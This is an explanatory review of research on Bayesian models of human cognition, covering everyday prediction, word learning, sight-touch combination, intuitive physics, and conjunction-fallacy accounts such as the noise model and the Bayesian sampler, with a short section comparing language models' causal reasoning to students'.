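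The groups with an inhibitory link also provide no evidence that people were sampling. The exact network fit their answers as well as either version of the sampler did and used one parameter fewer, which makes it a slightly better description. The support for sampling comes from the contrast between the groups, which Rehder predicted in advance.

### Language models on the same questions

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up these errors. Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave four models the 11 questions that Rehder and Waldmann's students had answered. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro gave one cause a higher probability when the other was present, which is the opposite of explaining away.

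Later models differ more from people. Dettki found that 27 of 30 models and model settings explained away, 24 of them more strongly than the students did. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models and found that most also treated the causes as independent, as the network requires. Irrelevant sentences in the question made Markov violations more common and weakened explaining away in many models. Asking a model to reason step by step often reversed these effects, and the irrelevant sentences hardly affected the strongest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

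The comparison shows that the written description contains enough information to answer as a network prescribes, so people's errors do not come from a description that nobody could follow. It does not show that the models are more accurate than the students, because Rehder and Waldmann gave no base rates or causal strengths, and without them the questions have no single correct numerical answer. In the networks that Dettki, Wu and Rehder fitted to the answers, most models treated the stated causes as strong and nearly the only ones, while the students allowed more for unmentioned causes. The students' assumption is more sensible for real economies, but the instructions did not say which assumption to make.

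Unmentioned causes of the effect would justify the students' weak explaining away, but not their treating the two causes as related when the effect is unknown. To justify that, the students would have to assume a connection between the causes themselves. Some of the difference may also come from the slider they used to answer, which started at 50 and could have drawn their answers towards the middle.

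The models' answers are also a reason for caution about the mutation sampler. The sampler fitted three of the first four models better than an ordinary network did, with an estimated two to four samples each. Dettki, Lake and colleagues read this as a sign of associative influence on the models' answers, and nothing in the result suggests that the models imagined typical economies and changed them one variable at a time. If the sampler can fit answers that a different process produced, its good fit to human answers is weak evidence that people sample. Its correct prediction about the inhibitory link is better evidence, because an associative account would need adjusting to make the same prediction.

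## Predictions, words, objects and physics: tasks that Bayesian models fit

In the causal experiments, people reasoned about systems they had only just read about. Bayesian models do better on tasks that draw on long experience, such as guessing how long something will last, working out what a word means, judging an object's size or seeing that a pile of blocks is about to fall. Supporters of the Bayesian view often cite four studies of such tasks, and critics have looked closely at all four.

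### Predicting a total from a part

Suppose a film has taken $40 million so far, and someone wants to predict its final total. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, treat this as a problem for Bayes' rule. The hypotheses are the possible totals, and the prior is how common each total is among real films. For the likelihood, they assume that someone is equally likely to hear about a film at any point on the way to its total. A film that will take $50 million passes through half as many amounts as one that will take $100 million, so hearing "$40 million" is twice as probable if the total is $50 million as if it is $100 million. Totals below $40 million are impossible.

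Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which the prior probability of a total T is proportional to 1/T^g. The larger g is, the rarer the blockbusters. The likelihood is 1/T for any total at least as large as the observed amount t, so the posterior is proportional to 1/T^(g+1). Adding up the posterior above some value x gives

P(total > x | t) = (t / x)^g

The model's forecast is the median of the posterior, the value that the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Setting (t / x)^g to 1/2 and solving for x gives

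x = 2^(1/g) × t

If g is 1, the multiplier is 2, so an observed value of 30 gives a forecast of 60. If g is 2, the multiplier is the square root of 2 and the forecast is about 42. For real films the multiplier is about 1.5, so the model predicts $60 million for the film that has taken in $40 million.

Multiplying by 1.5 does not work for life spans, because it would imply that a ten-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112. Life spans follow a bell curve with a mean of about 75 years, so the best forecast is close to 75 for anyone much younger and then rises gradually, always a little ahead of the person's age. For the reigns of pharaohs, the best rule adds the same number of years however long the reign has already lasted.

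Griffiths and Tenenbaum gathered data that included the box-office takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems, and surveyed 350 undergraduates. Each student made one prediction about each of five phenomena, starting from one of five values. For life spans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives, the students' median answers were indistinguishable from the model's forecasts. Their answers were also close to the forecasts for cake baking times, which follow no simple curve. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did not adjust the model to fit the answers in these six cases. A Bayesian who used the same vague prior for everything, proportional to 1/T, would always predict double the observed value, and so would expect an 18-year-old to die at 36.

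The students overestimated the pharaohs' reigns. The true distribution implies adding about 6.5 years to the reign so far. In a follow-up, 35 students estimated a typical reign at 30 years, which is far too long. A prior based on that estimate implies adding about 12 years, which fits the original answers well. So the students seem to have known the shape of the distribution but not its scale. The result for time spent on hold is weaker evidence, because the true distribution is unknown and Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose a prior that matched the answers.

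### Favourite lines and blockbusters

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accept the model's prior for poems but reject its likelihood. The students were told which line of a poem was a friend's favourite, such as line 5, and had to guess the poem's length. The model assumes that the favourite is equally likely to be any line in the poem. In their supplement to *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis found that favourite passages collected by the Academy of American Poets cluster at the beginnings and ends of poems. They also compared the predictions for the number of lines still to come, since any sensible model will predict that a poem with a 67th line has at least 67 lines.

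| Position of the favourite line | Students' answers | Original model | Model using real favourite passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 more lines | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| 67 | 28 | 19 | 2 |

The original model fits less well when the lines already read are left out of the comparison, but it is still much closer to the students' answers than the better-informed model. So the students answered roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes for someone who thinks favourite lines fall at random. If the Academy's collection is typical, that belief is false and their answers were not optimal.

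Marcus and Davis raise a similar problem about films, which earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* earned $158 million in its first three days, so hardly anyone could have heard that it had earned $10 million so far. If the question is about a film now showing, the film has probably already earned most of its total, and the students' forecasts were too high.

These objections weaken the claim that people are optimal more than the claim that they combine a prior with evidence. Modellers have partly conceded this. Griffiths and colleagues agreed in their 2012 reply to Bowers and Davis that an argument for optimal behaviour on a task needs strong constraints. Goodman, Frank and colleagues replied to Marcus and Davis in *Relevant and Robust* (2015) that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis". An answer can be optimal under one set of assumptions and poor under another, so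 a modeller who calls people's answers optimal has to show that the assumptions are right.

### Individuals or crowds

No student made more than one prediction about the same phenomenon, so the model closely fits the median of a group. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), reusing the title *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, showed that a group can look Bayesian when none of its members is. In their model, a person remembers only two cases, such as the ages at which two relatives died. Asked about a man of 50, she discards any remembered age below 50 and answers with the smaller of those that remain. If none remain, she adds a fixed percentage to 50. Two cases are a crude guide to life spans, but different people remember different cases, and the median over many people matched the 2006 data even better than the Bayesian model did.

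Asking each person many questions should settle the matter, and Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, did this in a way that made the two models' predictions differ sharply. They asked 35 people 20 questions about each phenomenon, using each answer to help set the next question. If someone predicted that a man would die at 80, the next question was about a man whose age the computer picked at random between 0 and 80.

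Suppose someone has only two memories, of deaths at 70 and 89. Eventually the computer picks an age below 70, and she answers 70. Every age it picks after that is also below 70, so she keeps giving the same answer. If a Bayesian instead answers with a random draw from the posterior, the answers come to follow the prior over many rounds, whatever the first question was. This happens because, if the totals already follow the prior, picking a random point within each one and then drawing a new total from the posterior leaves their distribution unchanged.

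Lewandowsky and colleagues used the last ten rounds to measure how much each person's answer rose with the number in the question. This slope is zero if the person always gave the same answer.

| Phenomenon | Average slope | People with a slope of zero or less, out of 35 | Average slope predicted by the memory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings | 0.86 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Reigns of pharaohs | 0.82 | 3 | 0.04 |
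| Poem lengths | 0.65 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Cake baking times | 0.22 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Life spans | 0.22 | 9 | 0.00 |
| Film running times | 0.13 | 16 | 0.00 |

Most people did not settle on a constant answer. Many did only for life spans and running times, the two phenomena where a Bayesian's forecasts also barely change over most of the range. Overall, the distribution of answers in the last ten rounds was also much closer to the Bayesian predictions than to those of the two-memory model, although the two-memory model did slightly better for poems and life spans.

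The experiment shows that people don't rely on a small, fixed set of memories. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that people could still have many memories and recall a few different ones each time, giving more weight to shorter totals. Such people would give Bayesian answers without calculating with Bayes' rule, like the listener who told "bear" from "pear" by comparing memories.

The 2006 model gives the median of the posterior, while people in the 2009 study answered as if they drew from it at random. The two results are consistent because the median of many random draws is close to the posterior median. But a person who draws at random will usually be further from the truth than one who always gives the median.

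### Learning a word from a few examples

A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "dog" could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals or that one pet, and nobody tells her which things are not dogs. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) arrange the hypotheses about a word's meaning in a tree, with narrow categories inside broader ones. They build the tree from people's ratings of how similar pairs of objects are, and also use it to set the prior.

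If the examples are random members of the category that the word names, each has a probability of 1/K under a category with K members. The likelihood of n examples is then (1/K)^n, which increasingly favors smaller categories as examples accumulate. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

Suppose there are 100 dogs in the neighbourhood, of which 10 are Dalmatians, and a learner hears the made-up word "fep" for a Dalmatian. The probability of that example is 1/10 if "fep" means Dalmatian and 1/100 if it means dog, so the example favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1. Three Dalmatians favour it by 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 to 1. If the learner begins by thinking that "dog" is 20 times as likely a meaning as "Dalmatian", and considers no others, her beliefs change like this:

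| Dalmatians called "fep" | Evidence for the narrow meaning | Odds of "dog" against "Dalmatian" | Probability that a poodle is a fep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 50 | 2% |

If a word applied to all dogs, it would be a suspicious coincidence for three examples in a row to be Dalmatians, so the word probably means only Dalmatians. Older theories of word learning have trouble explaining this inference. A learner who only rules out meanings that the examples contradict gains nothing from the second and third Dalmatians, because they fit both meanings. A learner who tracks associations gains nothing either, because the features of dogs and the features of Dalmatians have both accompanied the word every time.

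Xu and Tenenbaum showed adults and four-year-olds one or several examples of a new word and asked what else it applied to. After one example, adults tended to extend the word to the familiar middle category, such as dogs, but children did so less than half the time. After three examples from the same narrow category, such as one breed of dog, both groups extended the word less far, and after examples from different breeds they became more likely to extend it to all dogs. The Bayesian model reproduced these shifts and fitted the answers better than the alternatives Xu and Tenenbaum tried.

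In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues challenged the result, arguing that people narrow the meaning only when they see the three examples side by side and can easily compare them, not when the examples come one after another. The size principle doesn't depend on timing. In 2018 Molly Lewis and Michael Frank replicated both sets of findings in 12 experiments with 600 participants. They found that the difference came from the order of the questions rather than the timing of the examples, because the effect depended on whether people met the one-example questions before or after the three-example ones. Lewis and Frank think that people were partly reasoning about what the experimenter wanted to convey. The effect therefore survives, but the results of any single experiment depend on its layout as well as on category sizes.

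The assumption that examples are random members of the category can also be tested. If someone names whatever happens to walk past, three Dalmatians are better evidence of which dogs live nearby than of what the word means. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues report in *Probabilistic models of cognition* that preschoolers extend a word less widely when a speaker deliberately picks examples from the category than when the examples come up by accident, as the Bayesian likelihood implies.

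Even infants seem to notice how someone picks examples. In an experiment by Hyowon Gweon, Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz, 15-month-olds watched an adult take three blue balls from a box and make each one squeak. The adult then handed them a yellow ball. When most balls in the box were blue, 80% of the infants squeezed the yellow one to make it squeak. When most were yellow, only 33% did, presumably because an adult who takes three blue balls from a mostly yellow box must be choosing them for a reason. Marcus and Davis, in *Still searching for principles*, object that the model used to explain this difference considers only four hypotheses, when infants might consider dozens. The difference itself does not depend on the model.

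Like the models of causal learning, the model of word learning starts from hypotheses that the learner can already represent. These hypotheses form a tree of categories derived from adults' similarity ratings.

### Combining sight and touch

Before testing a Bayesian model of perception, experimenters can measure the quantities it needs. In a 2002 study, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a virtual ridge that they could see, feel between finger and thumb, or both.

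Each sense gives a noisy estimate. If V is the height that vision suggests and σ_V is its typical error, and T and σ_T are the same for touch, the reliability of each sense is 1/σ². Suppose that the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and that all heights are equally probable beforehand. Multiplying the two likelihoods then gives another bell curve, whose peak is a weighted average:

combined estimate = w_V × V + w_T × T

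w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²), and w_T = 1 − w_V

Suppose the ridge looks 57 mm high with a typical error of 2 mm and feels 52 mm high with a typical error of 4 mm. The reliabilities are 1/4 and 1/16, so vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, and the combined estimate is 56 mm. Its typical error is the square root of 1/(1/4 + 1/16), or about 1.8 mm, which is smaller than that of either sense alone. If blurring the image doubles vision's error to 4 mm, the weights become equal and the estimate falls to 54.5 mm.

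Ernst and Banks first measured how finely people could tell heights apart by sight alone, at several levels of visual noise, and by touch alone. These measurements determined the predicted weight for each sense. They then had people use both senses, with small mismatches between the seen and felt heights, to measure how much each contributed. As the image became noisier, people relied less on vision and more on touch, closely matching the predicted weights. People also judged heights more precisely with both senses than with either alone, by about the predicted amount.

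Ernst and Banks's result is stronger evidence than the forecasts of film takings. Ernst and Banks measured each sense's reliability in one set of trials and predicted behaviour in another, while Griffiths and Tenenbaum had to assume what the students believed about how favourite lines and film reports arise. In a perceptual experiment, a single person can also make hundreds of judgments, so researchers don't have to infer an individual's method from a group's median. The model also predicts both the weight given to each sense and the gain in precision from combining them. A person who relied on whichever sense was better at the time would show neither the intermediate weights nor the gain.

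But perception does not always match the optimal model. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, note that when people have to detect a signal, they often fail to respond to uncertainty as the optimal model prescribes, and they systematically overestimate or underestimate how accurate their decisions are. One possible reason is that they misjudge how often signals occur.

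Lippl and colleagues also doubt that optimal weighting would prove that the brain represents probabilities. The weights in the formula minimize the average error of the combined estimate, so a system that adjusted its weights by trial and error to reduce its mistakes would arrive at the same values without a prior, a likelihood or a posterior. Such a system might also respond to something that usually accompanies uncertainty, such as blur, without representing the uncertainty itself.

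They propose two tests. A system that represents uncertainty should handle it the same way whether it comes from blur, darkness or a brief glimpse. It should also be able to use the same representation in a new task, with less practice than a system that had only learned a habit for the old one. For example, someone who had learned to distrust blurred images when judging ridges should also know when to decline a bet on the ridges' height. Ernst and Banks varied one kind of visual noise in one task, so their experiment included neither test.

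### Will the tower fall?

Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Tenenbaum extended the approach to intuitive physics in 2013. They showed people pictures of randomly stacked towers of blocks and asked whether each tower would fall. In another experiment, they asked which way it would fall.

Their model uses an approximate physics simulator, like those in video games. It assumes that seeing the tower gives a bell curve around each block's true position, adjusted so that no two blocks overlap, rather than calculating a posterior from a separate prior and likelihood. For each simulation, it draws a set of positions from these curves, runs the simulator and records whether the tower falls. If seven of ten simulated towers fall, it gives a 70% chance of falling. Battaglia and colleagues chose the amount of noise that best fitted people's answers.

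The model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with people's average judgments, against 0.64 for exact physics without noise. The difference comes largely from towers that would stand but look precarious. A small shift in one block's position would bring such a tower down, so the noisy simulator predicts that it will fall, as people do. The model thus explains people's mistakes as correct physics applied to slightly wrong positions.

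If that account of physical intuition is right, it should also apply to similar problems. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, which also depends on weights and distances. In one case, three discs hang three units to the left of the pivot and four discs hang two units to the right. The left side goes down, because 3 × 3 is more than 4 × 2. The model gets this right unless the typical error in judging position is above 1.7 units, which is implausibly large for a beam this size. Noise pushes the estimated positions in both directions about equally often, so the correct answer remains more probable. But children and many adults get such problems wrong, often because they count the discs and ignore the distances, a mistake that errors in perception cannot produce.

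People also make mistakes about how objects move. In a 1981 study by Alfonso Caramazza, Michael McCloskey and Bert Green, most participants thought that a rock whirled on a string would keep moving in a curve after someone let go of the string. Seen from above, the rock actually flies off in a straight line.

One reply is that these errors come from explaining motion instead of predicting it. In 2013 Kevin Smith, Battaglia and Edward Vul studied a ball swinging on a string. When people had to place a bucket to catch the released ball, or choose when to cut the string so that the ball would land in the bucket, their choices fitted correct physics with some uncertainty. When they had to draw the ball's path, their drawings varied from person to person and often broke the laws of motion. This reply explains the errors about the rock on the string well, since the 1981 task resembles the drawing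 task. It explains the balance beam errors less well, because people only have to say which side will go down, much as they said whether a tower would fall. This leaves a narrower claim than the original one, that people may simulate some physical events but use a rule such as "more discs, more weight" for others, including the balance beam.

Another problem arises even in tasks that seem to call for simulation. In 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how probable some event was, or how probable it was that two events would both happen. In three experiments, people rated the two events together as more probable than one of them. People are known to make the same mistake when judging others' jobs and characters, but it is more surprising here. If someone runs a set of simulations and counts the results, every case in which both events happen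 is also a case in which the first one does, so the combination can never have the higher count. Running a fresh set for each question could sometimes reverse the order by chance, but not consistently.

Ilona Bass and colleagues answered in 2021 that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant. Suppose a blue ball is rolling towards a red ball near a hole. Someone asked only whether the red ball will fall into the hole may picture it sitting still and say no. If asked whether the blue ball will hit the red ball and the red ball will fall in, the same person pictures both balls moving and finds the fall more likely. A model of this partial simulation closely fitted people's judgments, including their mistakes, in scenes like those of Ludwin-Peery and colleagues.

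Under this reply, simulation still describes the steps people take, but part of the Bayesian claim about their answers no longer holds. If the wording of a question changes how a person pictures a scene, she has no single set of probabilities for that scene. Each of her answers can be a sensible estimate given the objects she has in mind, yet together they can break the rules of probability.

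## Probability judgments and belief changes that break the rules

People who rated two physical events together as more probable than one of them alone broke the conjunction rule, under which P(A and B) can never be higher than P(A). Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Its best-known example is about a woman called Linda.

### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a short description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, but 85% of them chose it.

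To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist", Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When another group chose which statement to bet on, 56% made the same mistake. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% did.

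The fallacy also appears when the question doesn't use the words "and" or "probable". In one experiment, students bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and won $25 if their chosen sequence turned up. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Whenever the longer sequence turns up, the shorter one does too, but 65% of the students playing for real money chose the longer one. Doctors also committed the fallacy despite their expertise, ranking a typical and an untypical symptom together as more likely than the untypical symptom alone in 91% of cases.

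Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, and the longer sequence has a more typical share of green. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

People can depart from a Bayesian model without making a mistake. Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, points out that nobody calls people irrational for sorting objects into groups differently from the model, because sorting need not be inference. But the Linda question asks for probabilities, so an answer that breaks the conjunction rule is an error.

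Error rates depend heavily on how the question is asked. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of the students. When students instead estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made this error. Only 11% did when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

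### Base rates and natural frequencies

Counting people instead of quoting percentages also helps with base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to the prior. Most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists made this mistake with the breast cancer problem. David Eddy reported that physicians made it too, with a test that detects 80% of cancers and gives false alarms in 9.6% of healthy women. With the same prior of 1%, the posterior is 7.8%, but 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%. Kahneman and Tversky had concluded from similar results in 1972 that people are "not Bayesian at all".

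Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that this did not follow. A pocket calculator can multiply, but it would produce garbage if someone entered Roman numerals. They argued that human minds evolved to handle cases met one after another, not percentages. A doctor who cannot read could still estimate the probability of a disease from the patients she has seen, as in the earlier table of 1,000 women. If eight patients with a symptom had the disease and 95 did not, the probability that someone with the symptom has the disease is 8/(8 + 95), or 7.8%. She does not need to remember how common the disease is, because the counts already reflect it.

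Sixty students each solved 15 problems of this kind in two versions. The long version stated the base rate, the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The short version stated only how common positive tests were and how common it was to have both a positive test and the disease. An answer counted as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's written notes showed a Bayesian method.

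| | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Long version | 16% Bayesian | 46% Bayesian |
| Short version | 28% | 50% |

The students' notes also show their errors. With probabilities in the long version, about 30% of answers started from the detection rate or subtracted the false alarm rate from it, and so took little or no account of the base rate. In the cancer problem these methods give 80% and 70.4%, the range the physicians chose. But the most common non-Bayesian method across all versions was to report how often the disease and the positive test occur together, which is 0.8% in this case. That method uses the base rate but ignores the false alarms, so "base-rate neglect" describes only some of the errors.

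The gain extends beyond students and simple problems. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians reached the Bayesian answer with frequencies, and Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, found that frequencies also help in more complicated problems. A set of counts from one population helps, but saying "1% of women" instead of "a probability of 1%" does not.

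This is encouraging for medical education, but it is weak evidence that people calculate with Bayes' rule. Whoever wrote the problem has already combined the prior with the likelihood to get the 8 and the 95. The reader only has to see that the 8 are part of the 103, yet about half of the answers were wrong.

### Counting cases with a noisy memory

If people estimate probabilities by counting cases, they could break the rules of probability by miscounting. Tversky and Kahneman considered the idea that people's beliefs are coherent but distorted by error, and thought the evidence was against it. Costello and Watts revived the idea in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012).

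In their model, each remembered episode has a mark, yes or no, for a given event. A person estimates the event's probability by counting the yeses and dividing by the number of episodes. With a small probability d, she misreads a mark, in either direction. If the true proportion is p, she reads a correct yes in (1 − d)p of the episodes and mistakes a no for a yes in d(1 − p) of them, so on average

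mean estimate = (1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

If d is 0.1, an event that never happens gets an average estimate of 0.1, one that always happens gets 0.9, and one that happens half the time gets 0.5. This matches a common finding called conservatism, in which people avoid estimates at either end of the scale.

Suppose the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05 and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 0.045. The mean estimates, 0.14 and 0.136, are in the right order but differ by only 0.004. With 200 remembered episodes, a single estimate typically differs from its mean by about 0.02, so the estimate for feminist bank teller is higher about four times in ten.

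In this version of the model, the fallacy can never occur more than half the time. Costello and Watts point out that rates are between 10% and 50% in experiments that rule out misreadings of the question. To explain higher rates, they later assumed that conjunctions have more noise because there are two things to check. If d is 0.15 for "feminist bank teller", its average estimate rises to 0.7 × 0.045 + 0.15, or about 0.18. That is higher than the 0.14 for "bank teller", so most people in the model now make the mistake, nearly nine in ten with 200 episodes.

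### Sums that should stay coherent

Because the same formula distorts every estimate, the theory predicts that the distortions cancel in certain combinations. Suppose it is cold on 30% of days and rainy on 50%, with both on 20% and at least one on 60%. Probability theory requires

P(cold) + P(rainy) − P(cold and rainy) − P(cold or rainy) = 0

With d at 0.1, the average estimates are 0.34, 0.50, 0.26 and 0.58. Three of the four are wrong, but the sum is still zero, because the two added terms and the two subtracted terms each gain d. When there is one more added term than subtracted terms, the sum should be too high by d. For example, P(cold and rainy) + P(cold and dry) − P(cold) is zero in probability theory, but the average estimates give 0.26 + 0.18 − 0.34 = 0.10. The same reasoning explains why the parts of an event often seem more probable than the whole. If someone splits an event into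 n separate possibilities and estimates each, the total exceeds the estimate for the whole event by (n − 1)d on average.

Costello and Watts tested these predictions in two experiments. Sums in which the errors should cancel came out close to zero on average, although the individual judgments were biased. Sums with one extra term were all off by about the same amount. They argue that if people were using rules of thumb, there would be no reason for their errors to cancel.

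The cancelling sum is weaker evidence for the noise model than it seems, because a method that ignores probability theory can also produce it. Some psychologists think that people judge "A and B" by averaging the two probabilities with more weight on the lower one, and "A or B" with more weight on the higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, this gives 0.34 for cold and rainy and 0.46 for cold or rainy, which add up to 0.8, the same as 0.3 + 0.5. The sums with one extra term are a better test. With averaging, the example above is off by 0.38 and the error varies with the events, while the noise model predicts an error of 0.10 for all events.

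With extra noise for conjunctions, the model also no longer predicts that the sum is always zero. If "and" and "or" judgments both have a d of 0.15, the sum for cold and rainy becomes −0.02. The sum should be negative when both events are rare and positive when both are common. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) report in *The Bayesian Sampler* that the sum is zero on average across many pairs of events but deviates predictably for particular pairs, which fits the version with extra noise. Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018), in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, also tested the model against a rival based on the mathematics of quantum theory. Where the two models' predictions differed, people's judgments departed from probability theory in the way the noise model predicts.

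Costello and Watts propose that people count cases, and that counts automatically follow the rules of probability. They stress that their theory has nothing to do with Bayes' rule.

### A Bayesian reason for cautious estimates

Zhu and colleagues explain the same averages without any misreading. They imagine someone at a fair who wonders how likely she is to knock a coconut off its stick. She remembers or pictures one throw, and it succeeds. If she reported the proportion of successes, she would say she was certain to succeed, but a sensible person would not say that, because one case is very little evidence.

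In their model, the Bayesian sampler, she starts with a prior over how probable the event might be and updates it on her sample. For the kind of prior they use, the best estimate has a simple form:

estimate = (successes + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of samples, and β works like a number of imaginary successes and an equal number of imaginary failures. If β is 1, which treats all probabilities as equally likely in advance, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3. The average estimate over many samples is

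mean estimate = N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

This is the noise formula with d equal to β/(N + 2β). With eight samples and a β of 1, d is 0.1, so the sampler produces the same average estimates as a memory that misreads one mark in ten. Someone with limited time might draw only five samples for a conjunction, because each case needs two checks. The average estimate for the feminist bank teller would then be about 0.175, again above the 0.14 for the bank teller.

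The two theories disagree about judgments of one event given another. In the noise model, someone judging how often icy days are frosty counts the days she reads as both icy and frosty and divides by those she reads as icy. In the sampler, she pictures icy days, counts the frosty ones, and adjusts the result as usual. Suppose it is icy on 10% of days and frosty on 10%, and that 90% of icy days are frosty but only about 1% of other days are. Probability theory requires

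P(frosty | icy) × P(icy) + P(frosty | not icy) × P(not icy) = P(frosty)

In the noise model, the average estimates satisfy this equation, but in the sampler with a d of 0.1, the left side is about 0.24 and the right side 0.18. To distinguish the theories, Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments with closely related events, such as "icy" and "frosty". The sampler matched the average judgments better. Which theory better matched the spread of answers depended on how many samples the researchers assumed people draw.

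The sampler is more interesting for the Bayesian view, because its bias towards the middle is what Bayes' rule prescribes for someone with few cases. But neither theory explains every error. With a d of 0.1, the average estimate for the cancer problem would be 16%, far below the 70% to 80% given by the physicians, who were working from stated percentages rather than samples.

The Linda problem is also harder to explain than the formulas suggest. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for ratings from 1 to 9, the bank teller averaged 3.5 and the feminist bank teller 5.6. In both theories, average estimates move towards one half but never cross it. If 5 means one half, a rating of 3.5 puts the bank teller's probability below one half. The feminist bank teller can be no more probable, so the average rating for her should also be below 5. The scale ran from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely",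 so 5 may not mean one half, but the size of the gap suggests that something besides noise is involved.

### Judging support instead of probability

Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo proposed in 2013 that people judge how strongly the evidence supports a statement, not how probable the statement is. Suppose that 2% of women of Linda's age are bank tellers and 0.4% are feminist bank tellers, and that Linda's description changes these probabilities to 1% and 0.9%. "Bank teller" is still more probable, but the description is evidence against it and strong evidence for "feminist bank teller". Someone who judged by support would choose "feminist bank teller".

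The detail that the longer statement adds can be probable even if the evidence doesn't support it. In one of their problems, a woman has a degree in violin performance. People compare the probability that she is an expert mountaineer with the probability that she is an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or one who owns an umbrella. Nearly everyone owns an umbrella, so the mountaineer with an umbrella is almost as probable as the mountaineer. The noise model therefore predicts more errors with the umbrella, because the two estimates are closer together. If people judge support, they should make more errors with the music lessons, because the degree makes music lessons more likely but doesn't affect the probability that she owns an umbrella.

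Four experiments separated the probability of the added conjunct from the support that the evidence gave it, and found that the conjunction fallacy depended on the support rather than the probability. Crupi and Tentori (2016) used these findings to dispute Costello and Watts's explanation of the fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman found similar evidence in 1983. In their study, 58% of students judged it more likely that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the rate fell to 29%. A heart attack is evidence that the man who had it is old, but not that a stranger is. The errors that remain without this link could well come from noise, so each explanation may be right about part of the data.

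On the support account, people have some skill at weighing evidence. They judge how much a description raises the probability of a claim, which is a quantity Bayesians calculate and is similar to the causal support that matched people's ratings of drugs and genes. Their mistake would be to give this quantity when asked for the probability itself.

### Can approximation make people rational?

Relying on a few samples may explain many errors in people's probability judgments. Levy argues that models of this kind could not show that people are approximately rational, however well they fit. Under the Bayesian standard in philosophy, beliefs must exactly obey the rules of probability, and a mind that samples commits fallacies that break those rules.

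Levy examines what "approximate" normally means. It can describe a person who knowingly settles for an answer that takes less work, or a method that comes very close to the right answer, or as close as one likes. A physicist who simulates the orbits of several planets on a computer fits both descriptions. People who estimate a probability usually fit neither, because they don't deliberately choose a shortcut and a handful of samples does not bring them close. With eight samples, the Bayesian sampler is typically off by about 0.14 when the true probability is one half. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that more than 25,000 samples were needed to be practically certain of coming within 0.02.

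Levy suspects a mistake in the reasoning. Statisticians use sampling algorithms to approximate a Bayesian answer, and psychologists borrow these algorithms to describe people, but this does not show that people are approximating anything.

Some researchers respond by changing the standard, calling people resource-rational if they make the best use of limited time and memory. Levy replies that this standard measures how well people pursue their goals given those limits, while the original question was whether they believe what the evidence warrants. We still expect scientists to do better than the rough guesses we may forgive in shoppers.

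The reply is less decisive against the sampler than it may seem. Adding imaginary successes and failures makes estimates more accurate on average if the prior is roughly right, and accuracy is a goal of belief, not only of action. The time and effort of sampling explain why a person stops at eight samples, but not how the person uses them. Levy is still right that the resulting beliefs are incoherent, so the sampler cannot show that people meet the full Bayesian standard, but the argument leaves open whether people sample.

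### Evidence that drives people apart

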